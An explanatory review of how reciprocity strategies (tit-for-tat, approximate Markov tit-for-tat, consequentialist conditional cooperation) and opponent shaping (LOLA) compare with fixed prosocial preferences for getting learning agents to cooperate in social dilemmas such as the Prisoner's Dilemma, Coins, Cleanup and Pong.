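# Reciprocity and opponent shaping versus fixed prosocial preferences as routes to cooperation

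## Social dilemmas and two ways to make cooperation pay

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Crews that share a fishery face one because each profits from a bigger catch, but all lose if the stock collapses. Game theorists have long studied such games on paper. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, now use them to find out when artificial agents cooperate.

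One way to get cooperation is reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not. Another is opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its behaviour to influence what a co-player learns to do. (In this field, "opponent" means any other agent in the game, including friendly ones.) A designer can also give the agent a fixed prosocial preference, a concern for others' payoffs whose weights do not depend on how the others behave. One such preference is inequity aversion, which subtracts from an agent's reward when payoffs are unequal.

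### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the simplest social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists the agent's payoff first and the co-player's second.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In standard notation, T = 5 is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and S = 0 is the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

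A player scores more by defecting whatever the co-player does, getting 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the dominant strategy. If both players defect, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Neither can do better by switching alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and in a single round it is the only one.

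*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) gives the general conditions as T > R > P ≥ S and 2R > T + S. The second condition matters only when the players meet repeatedly. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) explains that it makes players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating every time. With the payoffs above, a pair earns 6 in a round when both cooperate and 5 when only one does.

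When the same two players meet repeatedly with no known last round, each can punish a defection in later rounds. How strongly this threat deters defection depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a payoff for every round of delay. Reinforcement learning papers often write it as γ, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls this difference in notation the most frequent source of confusion for people who read both the game theory and reinforcement learning literatures.

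Suppose the co-player uses grim trigger, cooperating until the agent first defects and then defecting forever. An agent that defects gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which matches or outweighs the gain when δ is at least 1/2, so a selfish agent that is patient enough will cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, the threshold rises to 2/3 because a defector can return to mutual cooperation after a single bad round.

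The threat of punishment fails if both players know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because nobody can punish them afterward. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

An open-ended game makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Under the folk theorem, a classic result on repeated games, as stated in Wolfe and Plotkin's *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), an equilibrium can support nearly any payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee for itself, provided the horizon is long enough. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, and the theorem does not predict which equilibrium real players or learning programs will reach.

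### Games for learning agents

Many experiments on artificial agents use games closer to video games, which researchers formalise as Markov games. At every step the game is in some state, which might include where the players stand and what lies on the board. Each player picks an action, the state changes, partly by chance, and each player receives its own numerical reward. A policy is an agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state, or after each history the agent can remember. A Q-function gives the discounted reward a player can expect if it takes a particular action in a particular state and everyone follows given policies afterwards. Q-functions help detect cheating because the difference between the Q-values of two actions is the player's expected gain from choosing one over the other.

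Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise its expected discounted reward. Self-play means training or testing an agent against copies of itself. A naive learner improves its own reward while treating its co-player as a fixed part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) expresses this using θ¹ and θ² for the adjustable parameters of the two policies and V¹(θ¹, θ²) for the first agent's expected return. The naive learner moves θ¹ in the direction that raises V¹, holding θ² fixed in the calculation. But a co-player that is also a naive learner is changing θ² at the same time, by the same method.

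Cooperation in a Markov game is a pattern of behaviour over many steps rather than a single action, so a definition of the dilemma has to compare whole policies. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones and plot a player's payoff from each against the number of other cooperators. They call the game a sequential social dilemma if players do better when all cooperate than when all defect, if a cooperator does better under universal cooperation than when exploited, and if players have a motive to defect. The motive can be fear, where a defector earns more than a cooperator when few others cooperate, or greed, where a defector earns more when most others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both fear (P > S) and greed (T > R).

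A policy that rewards past cooperation needs some record of it, and the current screen often contains none. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that agents who see only the current screen cannot sustain cooperation in the paper's games. They add that memory is not enough, because the equilibria in which everyone always defects still exist when agents have memory.

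### Why selfish learners tend to defect

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, the pairs averaged −1.98 per step, close to the payoff for mutual defection. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Two copies of PPO playing each other earned a joint 2 points per round out of a possible 6, which is the payoff for mutual defection in their version of the game.

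Part of the explanation is that the naive learner models its situation incorrectly. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the other players as part of the environment is exactly right when their policies are fixed but fails when they are also learning. An agent that makes this mistake doesn't account for what its own defection will teach the co-player.

Wolfe and Plotkin show when that calculation favours cooperation. In their game, a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, where b is larger than c. A strategy consists of p, the chance of cooperating after the co-player has cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after it has defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. If a learner cooperates slightly more often, its co-player's cooperation rises by r times as much, so the learner loses c and gains br for each extra unit of cooperation.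 The learner therefore benefits from cooperating more only if its co-player's r exceeds c/b. The simulations start with random strategies, whose average r is zero. Early learning makes players less forgiving, and once everyone always defects, no player has a reason to be the only one to change.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, add that the problem would remain even if learning always converged to an equilibrium. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, some very bad, and nothing in selfish learning steers agents towards a good one.

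This tendency has exceptions. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish learners with c/b at one half. When all of them learned at the same rate, the population ended in constant defection. When the rates varied widely, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, a forgiving form of reciprocity, and earned close to the best collective payoff. The slow learners had kept reciprocating long enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the others. Each agent in this model learns only two numbers and calculates its gradients exactly, so it is unclear how far the result carries over to neural networks that learn from noisy experience in a game with hundreds of steps.

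### Coins, Cleanup, Harvest and CleanUp-Lite

Lerer and Peysakhovich devised Coins for two players on a 5 × 5 board. Each player has a colour, and coins of both colours appear on the board. A player scores 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. If both players take every coin they can at equal rates, each averages zero points, because every coin gives one player 1 point and, half the time, the other player loses 2. Selfish self-play led players to take coins of both colours. The game has no separate means of punishment, so a player can retaliate only by taking the other player's coins.

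Hughes and colleagues used two five-player games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which each player sees only the part of the map around itself and earns 1 point per apple. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a river some distance away. Apples appear more slowly as waste increases, and stop appearing beyond a certain level. Every episode starts just past that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the river before anyone can collect apples. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if all five stay, they all get zero. Economists call this a public goods problem because individuals must give something up to provide a benefit everyone enjoys.

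Harvest is a commons problem in which players are tempted to take too many apples, and cooperating means holding back. Apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing a new apple if there are three or more apples within two squares, a 0.5% chance if there is only one, and no chance if there are none. A patch that the players strip bare therefore stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

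Players in both games can also fine one another with a beam. A successful shot takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. To check that the games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or to defect, for instance by taking away their ability to clean, and measured what each kind earned. Ordinary selfish agents, trained with a standard algorithm called A3C, failed to reach good collective outcomes in either game.

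CleanUp-Lite, from Meulemans and colleagues, shrinks Cleanup to two players on a 5 × 4 grid with a river along one edge and an orchard along the other. At each step, a new patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35 if there is room. An apple appears with probability 1 − D/3, where D is the number of dirt patches, so none appears when there are three or more. The game starts with three patches and no apples. Players clean a patch or pick an apple by walking onto it, and only picking an apple earns a point. They can also zap each other from up to two squares away. A zap succeeds nine times in ten and freezes its target for five steps, but takes away no points. Morri and colleagues regard the game as a coordination problem as much as a dilemma, because the highest total may require one player to clean while the other picks apples, and the cleaner then gets no reward from the game.

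### Changing the bargain or changing the agent

Reciprocity and opponent shaping leave the agent's goal selfish but change how much the co-player gains by defecting. A reciprocator retaliates, so a co-player who gets 5 today by defecting gets 1 tomorrow instead of 3. A shaper influences how the co-player learns. In Foerster and colleagues' LOLA, for example, an agent works out how its own policy will alter the co-player's next update.

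A fixed prosocial preference changes how the agent itself values outcomes. An agent that weights its co-player's payoff equally with its own values mutual cooperation at 6, either kind of one-sided defection at 5, and mutual defection at 2. Cooperation dominates, since 6 beats 5 against a cooperator and 5 beats 2 against a defector. The agent needs no memory or threats, and it will cooperate even in a single round. Inequity aversion instead penalizes unequal payoffs. If the penalty for finishing 5 points ahead is more than 2 points, the agent will prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. The two strategies can overlap, because a designer can also make the agent's concern for others depend on how they behave.

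The agent that counts both payoffs equally can be exploited, meaning that a co-player can gain by defecting while the agent keeps cooperating to its own detriment. Against a constant defector, the agent gets 0 every round while the defector gets 5. Hughes and colleagues concede that their own agents with a strong aversion to being ahead are "quite exploitable". How far selfish co-players can exploit each kind of agent is one of the two questions that divide the approaches.

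Reciprocity and shaping have their own difficulty when an agent has nothing to fear from the other side. Grim trigger kept a selfish player cooperating because defection gained it 2 now but lost it 2 in every later round. If the co-player cannot inflict that loss, a selfish player does better by defecting, however close δ is to 1. Hughes and colleagues built a small game of this kind, Dictate apples. One player starts with all the apples and a button that sends the uneaten ones to a second player in a separate room, who can do nothing in return. Pressing the button can only lower the first player's own score, so any reason to press it must come from concern for the second player.

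## Reciprocity: approximate tit-for-tat

### Tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known evidence for reciprocity comes from two computer tournaments described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984). Axelrod, a political scientist, invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and played every program against every other. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the fourteen entries, won. He then circulated the results, asked for new entries, and received 62 from six countries. Tit-for-tat won again, even though the entrants knew what had won the first time and why, and several had built programs to beat it or to take advantage of others like it.

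Axelrod attributes tit-for-tat's success to its combination of being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". A nice player is never the first to defect, which avoids needless conflict with other cooperators. A retaliatory player answers a defection, so the defector gains little by continuing. A forgiving player goes back to cooperating once its co-player does. A clear player follows a rule that its co-player can work out, which lets the co-player see that cooperating is the best way to deal with it.

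Being more forgiving helps a strategy against some opponents but lets others exploit it. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have scored higher than tit-for-tat in the first tournament. In the second it finished 24th, partly because of an entry called TESTER. TESTER defected in the first round. If its co-player ever retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it settled into defecting every other round, which never triggers retaliation from tit-for-two-tats. With the payoffs used here (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), TESTER then averages 4 points a round and tit-for-two-tats 1.5. When a player doesn't retaliate, its co-player learns that defecting works. Axelrod writes that he began the project believing one should be slow to anger, and that the value of retaliating quickly was one of his biggest surprises.

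The exploitative programs did not do well either. TESTER finished 46th because its losses against provokable programs offset its gains from soft ones. Axelrod also simulated a series of future tournaments in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank with its score. One exploitative program, HARRINGTON, gained ground for about 200 generations but had died out by the thousandth, because the programs it exploited had disappeared first.

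Tit-for-tat never outscores its co-player, since it defects only in reply. It wins tournaments by doing fairly well with almost everyone. Axelrod notes that the best strategy depends on what the others play, although tit-for-tat came first in five of six hypothetical tournaments in which he changed the mix of entries.

### How patient the co-player must be

The threshold of 2/3 for tit-for-tat comes from comparing a selfish co-player's possible plans. Only the co-player's last move affects what tit-for-tat does next. If the co-player cooperates now, it faces the same choice again next round, and a plan that was best once is best again, so it cooperates forever. If it defects, tit-for-tat will defect next round, and the co-player can either go on defecting or cooperate for one round to restore peace, after which it faces the original choice again. That leaves three plans to compare:

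| Co-player's plan | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | R/(1 − δ) |
| Always defect | T + δP/(1 − δ) |
| Alternate, defecting first | (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) |

Cooperating does at least as well as constant defection when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and at least as well as alternating when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Cooperating is a best reply when δ meets both thresholds, which are 1/2 and 2/3 here.

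Garrido-Merchán calculates the co-player's totals for a δ on either side of 2/3. At δ = 0.6, always cooperating is worth 7.5, always defecting 6.5 and alternating about 7.81, so the co-player does best by defecting every other round, much as TESTER did. At δ = 0.8, the totals are 15, 9 and about 13.89, so the co-player does best by always cooperating.

A tit-for-tat player can sometimes do better by not carrying out its threat. Suppose the co-player defects once by accident and is about to cooperate again. Retaliating starts a string of alternating defections, while letting the matter drop restores 3 points a round. This is the same comparison as before, so any player with a δ above 2/3 would rather let it drop. Lerer and Peysakhovich go as far as to say that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. But the two strategies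 score the same against tit-for-tat as long as nobody defects by accident, which is why Garrido-Merchán can call tit-for-tat a best response to itself at δ = 0.8. Designers of artificial agents can avoid the difficulty by committing the agent to the rule beforehand, so that it retaliates whether or not retaliating is in its interest at the time.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they start taking turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If both players make mistakes at the same small rate, they eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points, the same as if they chose their moves by coin toss. Making mistakes rarer only delays this, because tit-for-tat copies the other player's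 last move and has no mechanism for returning to cooperation.

One fix is to retaliate only some of the time. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes a strategy by four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each possible last round: both cooperated, only the co-player defected, only the player itself defected, and both defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat is (1, x, 1, x), so it forgives a defection with probability x. After one accidental defection, two generous tit-for-tat players defect (1 − x)/x more times on average before both cooperate again, which is twice when x is 1/3.

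However, generous tit-for-tat can be exploited if it forgives too often. If it cooperates with probability x after a defection, a patient co-player that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages (5 + 3x)/2 points per round. That exceeds the 3 points from steady cooperation when x is above 1/3.

Win-stay, lose-shift, written (1, 0, 0, 1), repairs mistakes faster. A player repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, earn 1 each, and return to cooperating. The strategy's weakness is that it cooperates with a constant defector every second round, so the defector averages 3 points, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

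### Tit-for-tat without a "cooperate" button

Copying the co-player's last move isn't a way to reciprocate in Coins, where the moves are up, down, left and right. An agent has to decide what cooperation looks like, notice when its co-player stops cooperating, and choose a response of the right size. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that training didn't produce reciprocity even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents could remember the previous round, so they could have learned tit-for-tat, and every game started as if both players had just cooperated. The agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the payoffs gave them no reason to exploit a cooperator.

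Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) builds in reciprocity by hand and uses learning only to produce the two policies it needs. Before the agent plays anyone else, its designers run self-play twice. The copies learn to defect when each receives its own reward, and to cooperate when each receives the sum of both players' rewards. Training on the summed reward is easier, because two learners with the same goal amount to a single learner controlling both players. The finished agent has both policies available when it plays a stranger, and it starts with the cooperative one.

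At each step it compares the co-player's actual move with the move that the cooperative policy would have made in the same position. The difference is the debit:

d = Q₂(s, actual move) − Q₂(s, cooperative move)

Here s is the state of the game, and Q₂ is the co-player's expected reward if it makes that move and both players cooperate from then on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator gives a debit of 5 − 3 = 2. In the experiments, the agent estimates the Q-values by simulating many copies of the game. Half start with the actual move and half with the cooperative one, and all continue with the cooperative policies for a fixed number of steps. The estimated debit is the difference in the co-player's average reward between the two halves.

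In the idealised version of amTFT, any positive debit brings punishment. Debits estimated by simulation are noisy, so the working version adds them up and punishes only when the total crosses a threshold. A high threshold prevents false alarms but lets the co-player defect more before being punished.

Once the total crosses the threshold, the agent plays its defecting policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the punishment costs the co-player more than it gained:

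V₂(cooperation from now on) − V₂(k steps of defection, then cooperation) > m × d

V₂ is the co-player's expected discounted reward and m is a safety factor greater than 1. The main text of the paper prints this inequality with its sign reversed, but the proof states it correctly. After the k steps, the agent disregards everything the co-player has done so far and cooperates again, whereas ordinary tit-for-tat would wait for the co-player to cooperate first.

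Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that the idealised version works if the co-player always has enough to lose. Let d* be the largest debit that any single move can produce. Their Theorem 1 requires that in every state

V₂(both cooperate) − V₂(both defect) > d*/δ

The condition divides by δ because punishment starts one step after the offence. If the condition holds, even a co-player that knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating whenever the agent cooperates and defecting whenever the agent defects. The proof checks one-step departures from that plan. During a punishment, the co-player gains nothing by departing, because the theorem also assumes that defecting is the best reply to the defecting policy. During cooperation, the co-player can gain at most d*, and because distant rewards count for very little, a punishment of some finite length k is always enough to outweigh that gain.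 The condition fails where the agent has no punishment that hurts the co-player enough.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition becomes 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, or δ above 1/2. This is essentially grim trigger's requirement and is weaker than tit-for-tat's 2/3, because amTFT can lengthen its punishments when the co-player is impatient. At δ = 0.6, where tit-for-tat fails, three rounds of punishment are enough. But amTFT sometimes needs a longer punishment than tit-for-tat, as at δ = 0.8, where it needs two rounds and tit-for-tat needs one. This is because a co-player can keep defecting during amTFT's punishment and earn 1 a round, but has to accept a round at 0 to restore cooperation with tit-for-tat.

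### The experiments in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins and in a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. The joint reward is highest when nobody scores, and agents trained on it learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. The researchers ran a tournament with 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies, all of the same length.

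Three measures summarise the results. Self-match is what a strategy earns against a copy of itself. Safety is what it earns against a defector minus what a defector earns against another defector, so a large negative number means the defector exploits it heavily. The incentive score is what a pure cooperator earns against the strategy minus what a pure defector earns against it, so a positive score means cooperating earns more than defecting.

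| Strategy | Coins: self-match | Coins: safety | Coins: incentive | Pong: self-match | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Pure defection | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, amTFT got almost all the benefit of cooperation when it played itself, and it was the only strategy against which a partner scored more by cooperating than by defecting. A cooperator earned 65 points a game against amTFT, while a defector earned 32, compared with the 109 it earned against a pure cooperator. A program that can only defect still gains from playing amTFT, because 32 points is far more than the 2 it would get against another defector. amTFT lost 14 points a game when it played a defector.

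The Pong numbers are harder to trust. In the paper's full list of pairings, amTFT earns −11 against a defector, which would make its safety score −4. Cooperators and defectors both earn −4 against amTFT, which would make its incentive score zero. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) reports another tournament with the same 18 pairs of trained Pong agents, in which amTFT scored −1.6 for self-match, −5.2 for safety and 2.6 for incentive. In all three sets of figures, amTFT loses far less to defectors than pure cooperation does, but it is less certain whether amTFT gives a Pong player much reason to cooperate.

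Grim is a version of grim trigger that starts with the same cooperative policy as amTFT but defects for the rest of the game if the co-player ever makes a move that policy would not have made. In both games it behaved almost exactly like a pure defector. Even against a pure cooperator in Coins it earned 109, the same as a defector did. Agents can take many routes to a coin, and two that learned to cooperate in separate training runs won't always choose the same one. Grim counts any difference in route as defection. amTFT's debit measures only whether the co-player gained by the difference, so it averages zero if two routes lead to the same result.

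The comparison with Grim also suggests that memory alone doesn't explain amTFT's lead over the pure cooperators and defectors. Garrido-Merchán warns that comparing an agent that has memory with one that lacks it tests the memory, whatever else the experimenters meant to test. The pure cooperators and defectors saw only the current state of the game, while amTFT also kept a running debit. Grim failed even though it, too, remembers past offences.

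A fixed defector can't learn to cooperate, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested amTFT with a selfish agent that was learning Coins from scratch. They held one player's strategy fixed as the "teacher" and trained the other by ordinary reinforcement learning. Learners paired with a pure cooperator learned to take its coins. Those paired with a defector also learned to take every coin, but more slowly, because a skilled defector left them few coins to practise on. Learners paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. Because the teacher's strategy was fixed, even a naive learner could discover by trial and error that taking the teacher's coins led to a period of lower rewards.

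This is the best evidence that amTFT deters exploitation, because the learner could look for any way of cheating, not just the one the defecting policy used. The evidence covers only Coins. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Pong failed because punishment could influence the learner only if it gave heavy weight to distant rewards, and that setting made the learning algorithm unstable.

### What amTFT takes for granted

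Approximate tit-for-tat is designed for two players. The agent keeps a debit for its one co-player, and that same player is harmed when the agent switches to defecting. In a five-player game such as Cleanup, an agent that stops cleaning the river to punish one free-rider also leaves fewer apples for the three players who did their share.

The agent must also know its co-player's rewards, because it uses them to calculate both the debit and the punishment length. This is reasonable in Coins, where everybody can see who picked up each coin, but much less so with a stranger whose aims are private. Morri and colleagues designed Reciprocal Q-Augmentation to work without this information.

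Both sides also need roughly the same idea of cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it as maximising the total reward, and they assume that any two cooperative policies are compatible and divide the total in the same way. These assumptions suit symmetric games like theirs. In a game where one player could do all the cleaning while the other eats, an agent may mistake a co-player that expects to take turns for a defector if it was trained on a different division of labour. Designers can train the cooperative policy on another goal, such as an inequity-averse one, without changing the rest of amTFT, but they still have to choose the goal.

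Forgiveness also lets a persistent defector exploit amTFT repeatedly, because amTFT tries cooperation again after every punishment. If the game never ends, this exploitation has no limit. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising the safety factor m after each offence so that punishments grow longer. But an agent that repeatedly mistakes an honest co-player for a defector would then punish it for longer each time.

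### When the co-player's actions are hidden

An agent can't calculate a debit for a move it didn't see. Peysakhovich and Lerer study this problem in Fishery, a game in which two players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other's moves. Young fish appear on one side and swim across, maturing on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so the players do best by letting young fish cross, but each is tempted to catch everything.

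In their solution, consequentialist conditional cooperation, the agent uses its own reward to judge whether the co-player is cooperating. ρ_CC is the agent's average reward per step if both players cooperate, and ρ_CD is its average if it cooperates while the other defects. The agent sets a threshold at (1 − λ)ρ_CC + λρ_CD, where λ, between 0 and 1, controls how lenient it is. It plays the cooperative policy while its average reward is above the threshold and the defecting policy otherwise. It trains both policies as amTFT does, so it uses both players' rewards during training but only its own during the game.

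Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. If the co-player cooperates, both players' average rewards eventually reach the mutual-cooperation level. If the co-player's behaviour keeps the agent's reward below the threshold, the co-player averages no more than it would under mutual defection. A co-player can exploit the agent's leniency, as in generous tit-for-tat, by taking a little and leaving the agent just above the threshold. Once the agent has stopped cooperating, the co-player can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which the paper calls "giving flowers to apologize".

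The guarantees require that average rewards settle in the long run and do not depend on where the game started. They also set no limit on how long this takes. For games of limited length, the agent simulates many games in advance, some where both players cooperate and some where it is exploited. It then sets a separate threshold for each time step, low enough that it rarely mistakes bad luck for defection. In Fishery games of 1,000 steps, the agents cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully.

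The method also did slightly better than amTFT on every measure in Pong, where the co-player's moves were visible, and it needed much less computation. It scored 0 for self-match, −4.6 for safety and 3.3 for incentive. Peysakhovich and Lerer then tested Risky Pong, in which a player who concedes a goal has a one in ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is still 2, so a debit based on expected rewards hardly changes. However, an agent that monitors its own score may concede several goals before it detects a problem. Over 1,000 steps, the method's safety score fell to −12.2 and its incentive score to −5.7, which means that a co-player did better by defecting against it than by cooperating. amTFT scored −3.1 for safety and 2.5 for incentive, although two copies of it did worse together than before, at −3.6.

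People seem to lean towards judging by results. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment by Cushman and colleagues in which one person divided money by choosing between a die that usually gave an even split and a die that usually gave an unfair split. The other participants' reactions depended heavily on how the die landed, even though the choice of die was better evidence of the person's intentions.

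## Opponent shaping: steering how the other agent learns

amTFT taught a selfish learner to cooperate in Coins by following a rule its designers wrote by hand. Foerster and colleagues think this limits how widely such methods apply, and they looked for a way to make reciprocity emerge from learning. They argue that if a co-player is learning, the agent's current behaviour affects how the co-player behaves later, so a selfish agent can benefit by teaching the co-player to cooperate.

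### The LOLA update

LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, assumes that the co-player is a naive learner about to take one step. Write ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the gradients with respect to θ¹ and θ², which list how much a quantity changes as each parameter of a policy changes. The co-player's next step is then

Δθ² = η₂ ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

where η₂ is its step size. Where a naive learner tries to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²), a LOLA agent tries to raise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after the co-player has taken the step. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

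V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The last part multiplies each change in the co-player's policy by what that change is worth to the agent, and adds up the results. Substituting the formula for Δθ² and differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives the LOLA update, in which η₁ is the agent's own step size:

change in θ¹ = η₁ ∇₁V¹ + η₁η₂ (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first term is the naive update, and the second is the shaping term. The shaping term's cross-derivative, ∇₁∇₂V², measures how a change in the agent's policy alters how much the co-player would gain by changing its own. Multiplying this by ∇₂V¹ moves the agent towards policies that make the co-player benefit from changes that also benefit the agent. If the agent's policy doesn't affect the co-player's incentives, the shaping term is zero.

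*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) points out that the essential step is to treat Δθ² as a function of θ¹. Earlier methods predicted the co-player's next policy and computed a best response to it, without accounting for how the agent could change the prediction. A full derivation produces one more term, because ∇₂V¹ also depends on θ¹. Foerster and colleagues dropped this term to focus on shaping, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) later restored it to make learning more stable.

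### Why the update leads to tit-for-tat

In Foerster and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

In a simplified case, suppose the co-player cooperates with probability y regardless of what happened before. The agent has a strategy like those in Wolfe and Plotkin's model, cooperating with probability p after the co-player cooperates and q after it defects. If every round counts equally, the co-player's gain from raising y is 2(p − q) − 1, so it gains more from cooperating when p is higher or q is lower. Because the agent always benefits when the co-player cooperates more, the shaping term raises p and lowers q until the agent reaches tit-for-tat, where p = 1 and q =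 0.

The naive term lowers both p and q, because cooperating lowers the agent's payoff whatever the co-player did last. If p, q and y all start at 1/2, the naive term pushes p and q down at a rate of 0.5 each. The shaping term pushes p up and q down at a rate of 4η₂. The agent therefore becomes more likely to return cooperation only if the co-player's learning rate, η₂, is above 1/8.

### LOLA's results in 2017

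Foerster and colleagues first gave their agents exact gradients. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners, and averaged −1.06 per step, close to the payoff for mutual cooperation. When LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they played tit-for-tat 66.4% of the time and their average return fell to −1.17.

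When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. LOLA also had the highest average return in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against several older learning algorithms.

In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when the agents could read the co-player's policy parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer the policy from the co-player's moves. Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately. The result has not been easy to extend. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) cites later work in which an improved version of LOLA made no significant progress on a simplified Coins, even with a fully cooperative reward.

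### When both players shape

LOLA's assumption about its co-player is false when the co-player also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent learns as if it could shape the other without adapting in return.

Lu and colleagues show that opponent shaping can backfire in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA agents soon learned to go straight with high probability, which forces most learning co-players to swerve. When two LOLA agents played each other, both kept going straight, and they averaged −85.96 points.

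Looking further ahead doesn't fix this. Meulemans and colleagues trained LOLA agents that simulated several naive learning steps by the co-player instead of one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while those that looked many steps ahead earned low returns. When they froze an agent that looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it, the learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the far-sighted agents hadn't become unconditional defectors.

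### Extortion

An agent can teach a co-player to cooperate without always cooperating itself. In the simplified game above, the co-player gains by cooperating more when p − q exceeds 1/2. Suppose the agent always defects after the co-player defects and cooperates 60% of the time after the co-player cooperates. A co-player that always cooperates then averages −1.8, slightly better than the −2 from mutual defection, and would do worse by cooperating less. The agent averages −0.6, better than the −1 from mutual cooperation.

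Game theorists call such policies zero-determinant extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. An extortionate policy enforces a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs that favours the extortioner. In the example, the agent gains 1.4 over mutual defection for every 0.2 that the co-player gains.

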